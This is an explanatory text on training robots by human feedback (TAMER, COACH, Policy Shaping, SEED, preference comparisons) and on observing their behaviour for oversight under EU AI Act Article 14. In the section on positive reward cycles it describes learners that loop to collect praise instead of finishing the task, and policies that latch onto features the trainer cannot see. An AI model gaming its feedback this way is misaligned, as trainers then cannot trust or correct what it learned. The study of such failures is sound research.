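# Training robots by human feedback, and overseeing the behaviour they learn

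## Human trainers, learned policies and what can be observed

Training a robot by human feedback means changing how it acts by reacting to what it does. In the simplest arrangement, a person watches a robot arm and presses one of two buttons. She presses "bad" when the arm knocks over a cup and "good" when, on a later try, the gripper closes around it. After enough presses, the arm picks up the cup on most attempts, although nobody has written a program for picking up cups. The presses have changed the robot's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. This rule is usually a trained neural network.

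The trainer presses buttons to judge what she can see, which is an arm, a table and a cup. The policy works from camera pixels, joint angles and forces at the fingertips. Researchers use the term "state" for the learning algorithm's representation of the situation, which can leave out things the trainer sees and include things she doesn't. If the cup always stands on the left side of the table, a policy that reaches for cups and a policy that reaches to the left will earn the same button presses.

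This matters both during teaching and once the robot is at work, when an observer has to monitor it. The observer may or may not be able to change the policy. Oversight is the observer's ability to understand and predict the robot's behaviour, detect faults in it, correct it and stop it.

### States, actions and values

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of the field, describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For the arm, the five parts could look like this:

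- S is the set of states. One of them is "gripper five centimetres above a wet cup".
- A is the set of actions, here "close the gripper" and "lower the hand".
- T is the transition function. It gives Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Closing the gripper from five centimetres up catches the cup six times in ten.
- R is the reward function, and R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. If a lifted cup counts 10 and a dropped one 0, closing the gripper now earns 6 on average.
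- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count today. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, π(s, a) = Pr(a | s). Early in training, a robot arm in a given state might close its gripper half the time and lower its hand the other half.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from there if it keeps following π:

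V^π(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)]

The action value is the same expectation for a robot that takes one particular action first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The advantage is the difference between the two, or how much better or worse an action is than what the current policy would do on average:

Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

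In a made-up example, closing the gripper at once ends the attempt and has an action value of 6. Lowering the hand earns nothing by itself but brings the gripper level with the cup, a state with a value of 8, so its action value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With the half-and-half policy, the present state is worth 6.6, so lowering the hand has an advantage of +0.6 and closing the gripper has an advantage of −0.6. If the policy improves until it lowers the hand nine times in ten, the present state is worth 7.08. The advantage of lowering the hand then shrinks to 0.12, because an advantage is always relative to how good the robot already is.

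The robot isn't given these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. One common design, the actor-critic method, keeps a running estimate of V (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). After each step it computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received. A positive δ makes the last action more likely in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely. If the arm closes its gripper too early but still catches the cup, δ is 10 − 6.6 = +3.4. If the cup slips, δ is −6.6. Over many tries these average out to −0.6, the true advantage, but a single lucky catch makes closing early look like a very good action. It looks that way to a trainer too, and a trainer who presses "good" for it rewards the worse of the two actions.

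In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function R in advance and the robot explores alone. Najar and Chetouani note that this process is slow, that designing useful intermediate rewards takes expert knowledge, and that letting a robot explore freely raises safety problems. Using human trainers is one way to avoid these drawbacks.

### Four ways to teach

The two buttons are only one way to give a robot feedback. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a position paper by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, sorts what people tell robots into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Its examples are a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it encounters an unfamiliar tool, and a wheelchair that adjusts how it navigates as its user reacts. The paper grew out of three workshops and appeared in ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction in March 2026.

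In a demonstration, the teacher shows the robot how to do a task by steering it with a joystick, guiding its arm by hand or doing the task while it watches. This gives the robot examples of which action to take in which state. Demonstrations suit complex tasks and come naturally to people, but they cover only the situations the teacher thought to show, and she has to be able to do the task.

In a correction, the teacher responds to something the robot did by saying what was wrong, pushing the arm onto a better path, or briefly taking over the controls. For a small adjustment, this takes less work than a new demonstration. But the teacher must identify the error accurately, and a series of small corrections may never teach the robot the whole task.

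Evaluation is a binary or numerical judgement of the robot's recent behaviour, such as a button press, that doesn't indicate what to do instead. Papers often call it "feedback", but Najar and Chetouani find that word used for corrections as well, so "evaluative feedback" is the safer term. It is the easiest signal to give and among the hardest to interpret. Baraka and colleagues distinguish three readings: an algorithm can treat the judgement as a reward, as the target of a supervised prediction (as TAMER does), or as something close to an advantage (as COACH does). If a trainer stops praising a movement once the robot has mastered it, her silence is what the advantage reading predicts, but an algorithm that assumes a fixed reward would treat it as a sign that the movement has lost its value.

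In ranking, the teacher puts several recorded attempts in order. This can capture preferences that she couldn't express as a number, and it helps when nobody knows what ideal behaviour looks like. But a ranking doesn't show how good any attempt is in absolute terms. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton tuned for comfort. The wearer has trouble comparing two bad gaits, and there is no true comfort score to check her answers against.

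These strengths and weaknesses are the judgement of nineteen specialists, not the result of a head-to-head measurement. One structural difference is clear without such a measurement. A person can complete a demonstration before the robot has moved, but she has to watch the robot's behaviour, live or on video, to correct, evaluate or rank it, and she cannot correct or mark down anything she misses.

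Training by graded reward is older than the robots. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught a pigeon to peck at a spot by feeding it first for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only when its beak made contact. He called this shaping. It did not always work. When his students Marian and Keller Breland used food to train a pig to put a coin in a piggy bank, the pig began rooting the coin into the ground. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of teaching machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine much as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's early design for an "Advice Taker" that would learn by being told. Gullapalli and Barto, and Singh, brought shaping into reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, mainly as a name for extra rewards that speed up learning by marking intermediate steps. In their 1994 work on robot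 shaping, Dorigo and Colombetti used the word more broadly, for making an agent's behaviour converge on a target chosen in advance. Skinner's pigeon training fits that broader sense, although the definition doesn't require his method of raising the standard step by step.

### Seeing the behaviour and reading the decision

A robot's observable behaviour is the movements and effects that a person can see from outside, while its decision process is the computation that leads from sensor readings to action. People who worry about AI systems often say that they cannot see what the system is doing, which for a robot conflates the two. A policy is inspectable when people can follow its decision process because someone has written or displayed it in a form meant for reading, and opaque when they can't follow it.

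A system's behaviour can be visible even if its policy is opaque, and a readable policy can produce behaviour that nobody sees. A hospital delivery cart that runs on a page of if-then rules is both visible and readable, since everyone in the corridor sees it stop and a technician can look up the rule that stopped it. A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, is just as visible, but its policy is opaque. A bank's decision tree for loan applications works out of sight, yet an auditor with the file can trace any refusal branch by branch. A neural network that scores card payments for fraud on a distant server is both out of sight and opaque. Physical robots can be hard to observe too, and one that crawls through a sealed pipe is about as hard to watch as the fraud model.

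*Explanation through behavior*, a 2023 workshop paper by Belkaid at the robotics conference ICRA, makes the best-developed case for relying on observable behaviour. Belkaid starts by contrasting deep networks, whose output is hard to explain, with decision trees and rule-based programs, which people can describe step by step. He doubts that putting a network's processing steps into human terms, as much research on explainable AI tries to do, suits robots, because a robot that narrated every step would overwhelm its user with useless detail. He points instead to psychology and neuroscience, which have for decades inferred hidden mental processes from behaviour. A robot's control algorithm determines its actions much as a brain's computations generate behaviour, and a robot, unlike many other AI systems, acts in the physical world, where people can watch it. He concludes that behaviour can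 give insight into inner workings, and that engineers should make this a design principle.

The weakest step in the argument is from "visible" to "gives insight". Psychologists support their inferences with controlled experiments, changing one thing at a time. Someone who watches a robot unload a dishwasher changes nothing, and many different policies would unload it in the same way. Belkaid's own evidence also shows how readily people respond to meaningless signals. In an experiment from his group, participants played a strategic game with the humanoid robot iCub, which either met their eyes or looked away just before they chose a move. The gaze was unrelated to the robot's choice or theirs, but it still altered their response times and brain activity. He also acknowledges that participants in earlier studies sometimes misread robots' non-verbal signals, and that how to keep such signals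 meaningful in complex situations is an open question.

So he is best read as claiming that behaviour will inform an observer provided that engineers tie it to the robot's internal processes and then test whether people interpret it correctly. Most of the social signals in the experiments he reviews don't meet the first condition, because an experimenter triggered them by hand or a programmer scripted them.

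*Embodied AI*, a policy paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), argues that understanding a system matters more when it has a body, and gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly changes lanes. Other drivers can see the manoeuvre but not the reason for it, and by the time they see it, it may be too late to respond.

### Five abilities, and Article 14

Whether visible behaviour makes oversight better depends on what "better" means. The earlier definition of oversight lists five abilities, and an experimenter can test each separately.

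| Ability | A possible test | Closest provision in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Ask what the robot would do if one feature of the scene changed, then change it | (a) capacities and limitations; (c) interpreting output |
| Predict | Pause a recording just before a choice and ask for the next action | None of its own |
| Detect faults | Mix sound and faulty runs; count hits, false alarms and delay | (a) anomalies, dysfunctions, unexpected performance |
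| Correct | Let the person give feedback, then run the robot in old and new situations | (d) overriding or reversing an output, in part |
| Stop | Measure the time from the first sign of danger to a safe halt | (e) a stop button or similar procedure |

A person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone watching the arm that reaches to the left will predict its movements correctly as long as the cup stays in place, even though she misunderstands the arm's behaviour. A person can also stop a robot without knowing what went wrong.

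Article 14, the EU's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires providers to supply systems that people can oversee. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page overlaps with most of the table. The largest difference concerns correction. Point (d) lets the overseer disregard or reverse an output, but it doesn't require that she be able to change the policy to stop the fault from recurring. Point (b) has no row in the table. It concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is less an ability than a reason why people with all five abilities might fail to use them.

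The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as surgical robots, which are medical devices.

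Factory arms and warehouse vehicles fall under the Machinery Regulation, which the Omnibus moved into a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 does not. Instead, the European Commission must use delegated acts to add requirements reflecting the high-risk rules to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine.

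Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects to the interval. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no warning to explain the failure and no record from which to establish the cause. The article argues that the current Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, and that voluntary standards cannot replace them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, gives a calmer account. It says that the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, that its essential health and safety requirements hold in full, and that lawmakers meant to reorganise the AI duties without dropping them. But EUROGIP also says that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain, so it is still unclear how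 much of Article 14 will apply to an ordinary industrial robot.

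## Learning from approval and disapproval

A trainer can judge a robot's actions by pressing a "good" or "bad" button, which is recorded as +1 or −1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can treat these numbers as values of the reward function R and maximise their discounted sum. This often fails, because a robot can learn to keep collecting praise instead of finishing the job.

### Positive reward cycles

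Suppose a woman is teaching a wheeled robot to drive to its charging dock by pressing "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1). She presses "good" for each of two steps towards the dock, "bad" when the robot veers off, and "good" again when it turns back. Those four steps earn +2, or 0.5 per step, and the robot can repeat them indefinitely, whereas docking ends the attempt and the rewards. If the discount factor γ is 1, future rewards count in full, so circling forever earns an infinite total that no finite bonus for docking can match. Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A steady 0.5 per step adds up to 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.99, 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.7 at γ = 0.7.

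MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Five years earlier, Knox and Stone had called it the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. The learner gains reward by repeating the loop only if its trainer gives more praise than punishment, and nearly all trainers do. Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment, and one had given equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game had given more praise than punishment.

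In the hill-climbing task known as mountain car, a car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gather enough speed to reach the top. For each of 19 trainers, Knox and Stone fitted a model that predicted the trainer's feedback for any state and action, then ran an ordinary reinforcement learner on the model's output at 15 different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 learners got the worst possible score by using up the 400-step limit without reaching the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them failed in the same way. Yet every learner collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

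Those 19 people had been training a program that used only immediate feedback, so they may have adapted to it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained a simulated robot in a 30-cell maze, with γ fixed at one of five values. Success fell as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.7, and each group had only seven to ten members. Thirty-five of the 42 trainers had produced at least one loop with net praise. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group complained that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

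Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a way for a robot to learn from praise while still taking long-term reward into account. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and the learning algorithm treated the whole session as one unbroken task, so reaching the goal did not end the praise. Performance in the maze was then generally good at every γ below 1. The robot could also learn where the goal was instead of only which way to turn in each cell, which helps when somebody blocks the usual route. But the method recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is feasible with 30 cells but not for a robot arm. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on cells near the robot, as many algorithms for larger tasks do, performance dropped again.

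Most researchers instead stopped treating feedback as reward. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with a virtual animal and found that people's feedback fitted a model of comments on single actions better than a model of rewards to accumulate. Under the first model, "good" means "that was the right thing to do", and a robot gains nothing by hearing it repeatedly.

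### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008) based TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on the argument that a trainer has already thought about an action's consequences by the time she judges it. Someone who presses "good" when the arm lowers its hand towards the cup does so because she can see that a grasp is coming. If her press already includes this long-term judgement, the robot can simply do whatever she would approve of most right now, without adding up future presses.

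Turning this idea into a policy takes three steps: credit assignment, a regression that predicts the trainer's feedback, and a greedy choice of action.

Credit assignment comes first because people are slow. Suppose the arm starts a new action every 0.3 seconds. It moves over the cup from 0 to 0.3 s, lowers its hand from 0.3 to 0.6 s, closes the gripper from 0.6 to 0.9 s and then begins to lift. The trainer presses "good" at 1.0 s. The lift is only a tenth of a second old, too recent for her to have reacted to it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe the reaction time by a probability density f over possible delays, and define an action's share of the credit as the probability that the press was aimed at it:

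c_i = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the stretch of past time that action i occupied

If all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 s are equally likely, the trainer was reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 s on the clock. That 0.6 s window contains 0.1 s of moving, 0.3 s of lowering and 0.2 s of closing, so these actions get 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 of the credit, and the lift gets none. If the closing of the gripper pleased her, most of the credit has gone to the wrong actions. One press can't show which action pleased her, but many presses, at slightly different moments and after slightly different sequences, gradually can.

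The next step is a regression. The learner keeps a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in state s, and adjusts it whenever a press arrives. In the simplest version of the 2009 method each state-action pair has a single weight, which is also its predicted feedback. The learner computes the credit-weighted prediction for the recent actions, Σ c_i Ĥ(s_i, a_i), compares it with the press h, and changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that action's share:

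Ĥ(s_i, a_i) ← Ĥ(s_i, a_i) + α c_i [h − Σ_j c_j Ĥ(s_j, a_j)]

Here α is the step size. With α = 0.2 and all weights at zero, the press of +1 raises the weight for moving by 0.033, for lowering by 0.1 and for closing by 0.067. The prediction for the whole sequence is now 0.078, so an identical second press gives an error of 0.92 and changes the weights slightly less. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights do not change, since she may be looking elsewhere or may be satisfied.

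Finally, in each state the robot takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, a = argmax Ĥ(s, a). This is reinforcement learning with γ = 0, which rules out positive reward cycles because the robot ignores future praise. Separate exploration is also largely unnecessary. If the robot keeps doing the wrong thing, the trainer keeps pressing "bad" until the predicted feedback for that action drops below that of another, and the robot tries the other action instead.

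Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris with nine trainers and on mountain car with nineteen, at least a quarter of whom couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' programs were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. Among the other methods compared that learned to predict rewards or values, the closest one that started from scratch needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program's play any further. Training with human approval was much faster at first but led to weaker final play, which may be an acceptable trade-off for a physical robot that wears out and breaks things.

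The drawback of γ = 0 is that the trainer has to teach every step. She has to praise the robot for the left turn at the corner and the right turn after it, not just for arriving at the dock.

### Nexi and the lost object

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal moved TAMER from simulation to Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. Every one to three seconds, Nexi chose to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The policy's only inputs were the distance and angle to an object, which the trainer could carry around the room while infrared cameras tracked it. The trainer gave feedback of +1 or −1 with a presentation remote, which also had a button to freeze the robot and prevent collisions. To predict the feedback for an action, the software looked up the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action before.

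Knox himself did all the training and taught five behaviours, changing only his feedback and the way he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach, but stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until the object is directly behind | 5.9 | 7.9 |
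| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from the object when it is behind the robot's back | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The times cover only the successful sessions. Knox and colleagues traced nearly all of the failures to a mismatch between what the robot was sensing or doing and what the trainer believed it was sensing or doing.

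One mismatch arose because Nexi needed a moment to speed up or change direction after choosing a new action. The software was already recording "turn right" while the robot still appeared to be driving forward, so feedback on the visible movement went to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues lengthened the actions to 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for everything else, so that a trainer had time to see each one.

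The most common cause of failure was that the cameras lost track of the object. When Knox carried it out of their range, the software kept using its last known position. Knox judged Nexi's movements by where the object really was, in his hand, so he gave a "bad" to movements that were correct for the recorded position. He and his colleagues fixed this with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. He then taught the four remaining behaviours in consecutive sessions.

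It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the alarm, because by then Knox had another half day of practice and a training strategy that he thought worked better. His failures are more informative than his successes, because he wrote the algorithm and was about the best-informed trainer a robot could have. He knew exactly which two numbers the policy used and still didn't notice when one of their sources froze.

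Another remedy is to match the trainer's view to the robot's. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which some people steered a robot with a normal video feed and others saw only what the robot could sense. The second group drove worse, but the robot learned more from their demonstrations.

### The virtual dog

TAMER's regression assumes that how much a trainer likes a given action in a given state is fixed. Knox and Stone doubted this from the start, writing in 2008 that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. They recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether the same action can earn praise from one trainer and punishment from another because of what the learner did before.

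In one experiment, people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50, for a scolding and a mild electric shock, and +50, for praise and treats, with zero for doing nothing. Each participant was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

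The experimenters had scripted every step, so the dog learned nothing. Its first two walks matched its label (bad, alright or good), and on the third it always took the alright route. All participants therefore saw the same first step on the third walk, and only the dog's past behaviour differed. The mean rating for that step was 9.8 after two bad walks, −18.3 after two alright walks and −10.8 after two good walks. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

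So trainers do judge an action against the learner's record. The ratings fit less well with the idea that trainers report an action's advantage. The dog that stayed the same received the lowest mean rating, perhaps because its trainers were annoyed that it wasn't improving. But an action that a policy always takes has an advantage of zero, so that dog's third alright walk should have left people indifferent. The harshest ratings should have gone to an alright walk from a dog that could do better. Individual ratings also varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in every group.

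### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless used the advantage as their model of feedback because it fits easily into an existing family of algorithms. They called the resulting algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans.

The derivation begins with a policy whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. Let ρ be the discounted reward the policy can expect from the start of the task. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises:

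∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The robot can't compute the double sum, but it doesn't have to, because it draws samples from it simply by acting. It visits states roughly as often as d(s) prescribes and takes action a with probability π(s, a). Dividing each sample by π(s, a) prevents common actions from counting too heavily, and leaves an update for a single moment t:

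Δθ = α [∇π(s_t, a_t) / π(s_t, a_t)] Q^π(s_t, a_t)

Subtracting any quantity that is the same for all actions in a state makes no difference on average. The probabilities of the actions always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the subtracted part cancels. If that quantity is the state's value V^π(s), what remains is Q − V, the advantage. An actor-critic algorithm has to estimate it with a critic. COACH has no critic and puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

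Δθ = α [∇π(s_t, a_t) / π(s_t, a_t)] f

If f equals the advantage on average, repeated updates take the policy to a local optimum, a point from which no small change improves it. In the made-up example under "States, actions and values", the arm lowers its hand half the time and closes its gripper half the time, with advantages of +0.6 and −0.6. If a single parameter controls the choice through a logistic function and α is 1, the parameter rises by 0.3 whether the trainer answers a lowering with +0.6 or a closing with −0.6. After either signal, the arm lowers its hand 57% of the time.

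The same behaviour can deserve praise early in training and punishment later. Suppose the arm can sweep the cup off the table, push it aside or pick it up, and that these actions are worth 2, 5 and 9, provided the arm acts perfectly afterwards. At first the arm nearly always sweeps the cup off, so the state is worth about 2 and pushing has an advantage of +3, which deserves praise. Once the arm nearly always picks the cup up, the state is worth about 9 and pushing has an advantage of −4, which deserves punishment. If the arm only mixes sweeping and picking up, the advantage of pushing changes sign when the arm picks the cup up in three attempts out of seven, because the state is then worth exactly 5. Skinner raised the standard for his pigeon in much the same way. An algorithm that assumes pushing always earns the same feedback would treat this change as inconsistency in the trainer.

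Trainers can also stop praising a skill once the robot has mastered it and the skill's advantage has shrunk to almost nothing. The robot keeps the skill because COACH changes nothing when the trainer gives no feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that, to give feedback equal to the advantage, trainers would have to "peer inside" the learner and observe its policy. In practice, trainers estimate the policy from the actions they see.

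Some errors in that estimate do little harm. A trainer who overrates the arm's general skill in some state will be too strict about every action there by the same amount, and this constant cancels out just as V did. An error about what the arm will do next is more serious, because Q^π depends on those later actions. For example, lowering the hand is only a good move if the arm then closes its gripper around the cup. A trainer who assumes it will do so will praise the lowering even if the current policy always drifts to the left afterwards. COACH's guarantee of reaching a local optimum doesn't apply to her feedback, because she is judging a policy that the robot doesn't have.

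### The TurtleBot trials

For a hardware test, MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose one of five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, or do nothing. The policy's input was a set of coarse grids that recorded where the pink of a ball or the orange of a cylinder's top appeared in the camera image. The trainer saw the ball and the cylinder but not the grids.

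The robot made 30 decisions a second, so the trainer could not single out one action with a button press. COACH assumed a delay of six steps, about 0.2 seconds, and kept a fading record of earlier actions so that a press also affected those. For presses of +1 and −1, an action's weight in the record halved in a little under half a second, while for +4 it took almost four minutes to halve. Since no session lasted two minutes, pressing +4 approved more or less everything the robot had done so far.

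A co-author taught the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including checking the result. Three were following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to drive up to the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were on the floor, the robot shuttled between them. For the fifth, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training, using the ball as a lure to lead the robot to the cylinder and then pressing +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

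With TAMER, the same trainer succeeded with the first three behaviours but failed with the two that built on earlier lessons. The robot kept forgetting what it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem reliably in a task where the robot should stay put whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They used a rapid burst of presses to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward, and then showed it both objects. The robot correctly stayed put, but when they rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward.

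The regression explains the result. Suppose the burst had taught the model to predict 5 for staying, and the model predicted 3 for driving forward. A single press of 1 is lower than the predicted 5, so it pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1. Once that prediction falls below 3, the robot drives forward. In COACH, any positive number, however small, makes the last action more likely.

The comparison is limited because it is qualitative and its only trainer helped write the paper that introduced COACH. The trainer also praised the robot less as it improved, which suits COACH but causes trouble for TAMER. A trainer who kept praising at a constant rate might have had fewer problems with TAMER, though the dog study gives some reason to think that such trainers are uncommon.

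### Policy Shaping

Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a press neither as a quantity to predict nor as an advantage, but as a fallible vote on whether an action is right. (MacGlashan and colleagues use the same name for the trainers' habit of praising an improvement and later punishing it, which is unrelated.) Let C be the probability that a press is correct, and let Δ be the number of "good" presses minus the number of "bad" ones for action a in state s. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, and the presses err independently, Bayes' rule gives:

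Pr(a is right in s) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, one net vote gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. If C is 0.5, the presses are random and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are. A robot that also learns from a reward function can multiply this probability by the one its own experience assigns to the action, then rescale so that the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1. Strong evidence from either source then outweighs weak evidence from the other.

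The formula handles accidental button presses well, which TAMER and COACH don't model. It has more trouble when a trainer raises her standards, because it keeps counting all her earlier votes. If she praised pushing the cup aside three times in the first minute, she has to press "bad" four times before the algorithm rates pushing as more likely wrong than right. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a general weakness of Policy Shaping and similar algorithms, which assume that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour.

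### Camera images and whole skills

Nexi's policy used two numbers, and the TurtleBot's used a few colour grids. Engineers had designed both for the task. Warnell and colleagues (2018) replaced TAMER's simple reward model with a deep neural network that could take in screen images, and tested this Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling. A year later, Arumugam and colleagues did the same for COACH in the video game Minecraft. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH removed the need to hand-pick visual features, but both controlled simulated bodies.

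On real robot arms, the greater obstacle was the number of judgements required. A controller may issue a hundred small commands to pick up one object, too many for anyone to rate sensibly. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) had people judge entire skills instead. Their system, SEED, gives the robot a few ready-made movements: reach, pick, place, push and release. The policy only chooses a skill and its parameters, such as where to grasp. As in TAMER, a network learns to predict the trainer's judgement, and the policy learns to make choices that the network predicts she will approve of.

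The trainer judges an action before the robot performs it. A screen shows the workspace, with a red dot where the gripper would go and a green bar for its orientation. If the dot is too far from the handle of a broom, for example, she presses "bad" and the arm does not move. In 2013, Knox and colleagues planned a similar approach, in which the robot Nexi would signal its intentions so that a trainer could punish a harmful action before it happened.

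Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED on a Franka arm with three tasks: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy in a drawer and closing it, and cooking a hot dog by moving a skillet to the stove, then a sausage to the skillet and on to a bun. One person trained the robot twice on each task. SEED learned all three, while TAMER, with the same amount of feedback on individual low-level commands, never completed any of them. In the sweeping task, 1.1% of SEED's decisions led to a safety violation, compared with 8.5% for a method that used the same kind of skills but no human feedback. TAMER's rate was lower, at 0.25%, but each of its decisions is a single low-level command, so the figures aren't comparable.

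Much of this depends on skills that SEED's engineers wrote by hand. Two depth cameras also estimate the positions of the objects, and the policy receives those estimates as a short list of numbers instead of raw images. The display shows the trainer where the arm is about to go, which closes part of the gap that spoiled the Nexi sessions, but it doesn't show her why the policy chose that spot. A dot on the broom handle looks the same whether the policy has learned to aim for the handle or for a place on the table where the handle always lies.

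Baraka and colleagues still used TAMER and COACH as their examples of how to interpret evaluative feedback in their 2026 review of the field. Other lines of work changed the trainer's task. In one, the trainer compares two recordings of the robot's behaviour, which avoids the difficulty of pressing a button at the right moment with the right force.

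## Learning from comparisons of recorded behaviour

To train a robot by comparison, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. Her answers change the policy through a loop:

1. The robot acts under its current policy while the software records it.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the recordings, and the trainer picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The software fits a reward model to all her answers so far.
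4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the robot goes back to step 1.

Unlike TAMER, the algorithm adds up predicted rewards over time, as it would if an engineer had written the reward function. The trainer therefore doesn't have to teach every step, and the robot can practise for days using an hour of the trainer's answers.

### From choices to rewards

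The trainer supplies only choices, so the software needs a rule that connects them to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let r̂(s, a) be the reward model's output for one step, and let R_A and R_B be the sums of those outputs over clips A and B. The predicted probability that the trainer prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

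Suppose the arm lifts the cup in clip A, for a total of 2.0, and only nudges it in clip B, for a total of 1.0. The probability that she picks A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the model means adjusting r̂ to make the trainer's answers more probable. The loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two totals equals the probability the model gave to the answer she didn't pick, so an unexpected choice of B changes the gap 2.7 times as strongly as an expected choice of A.

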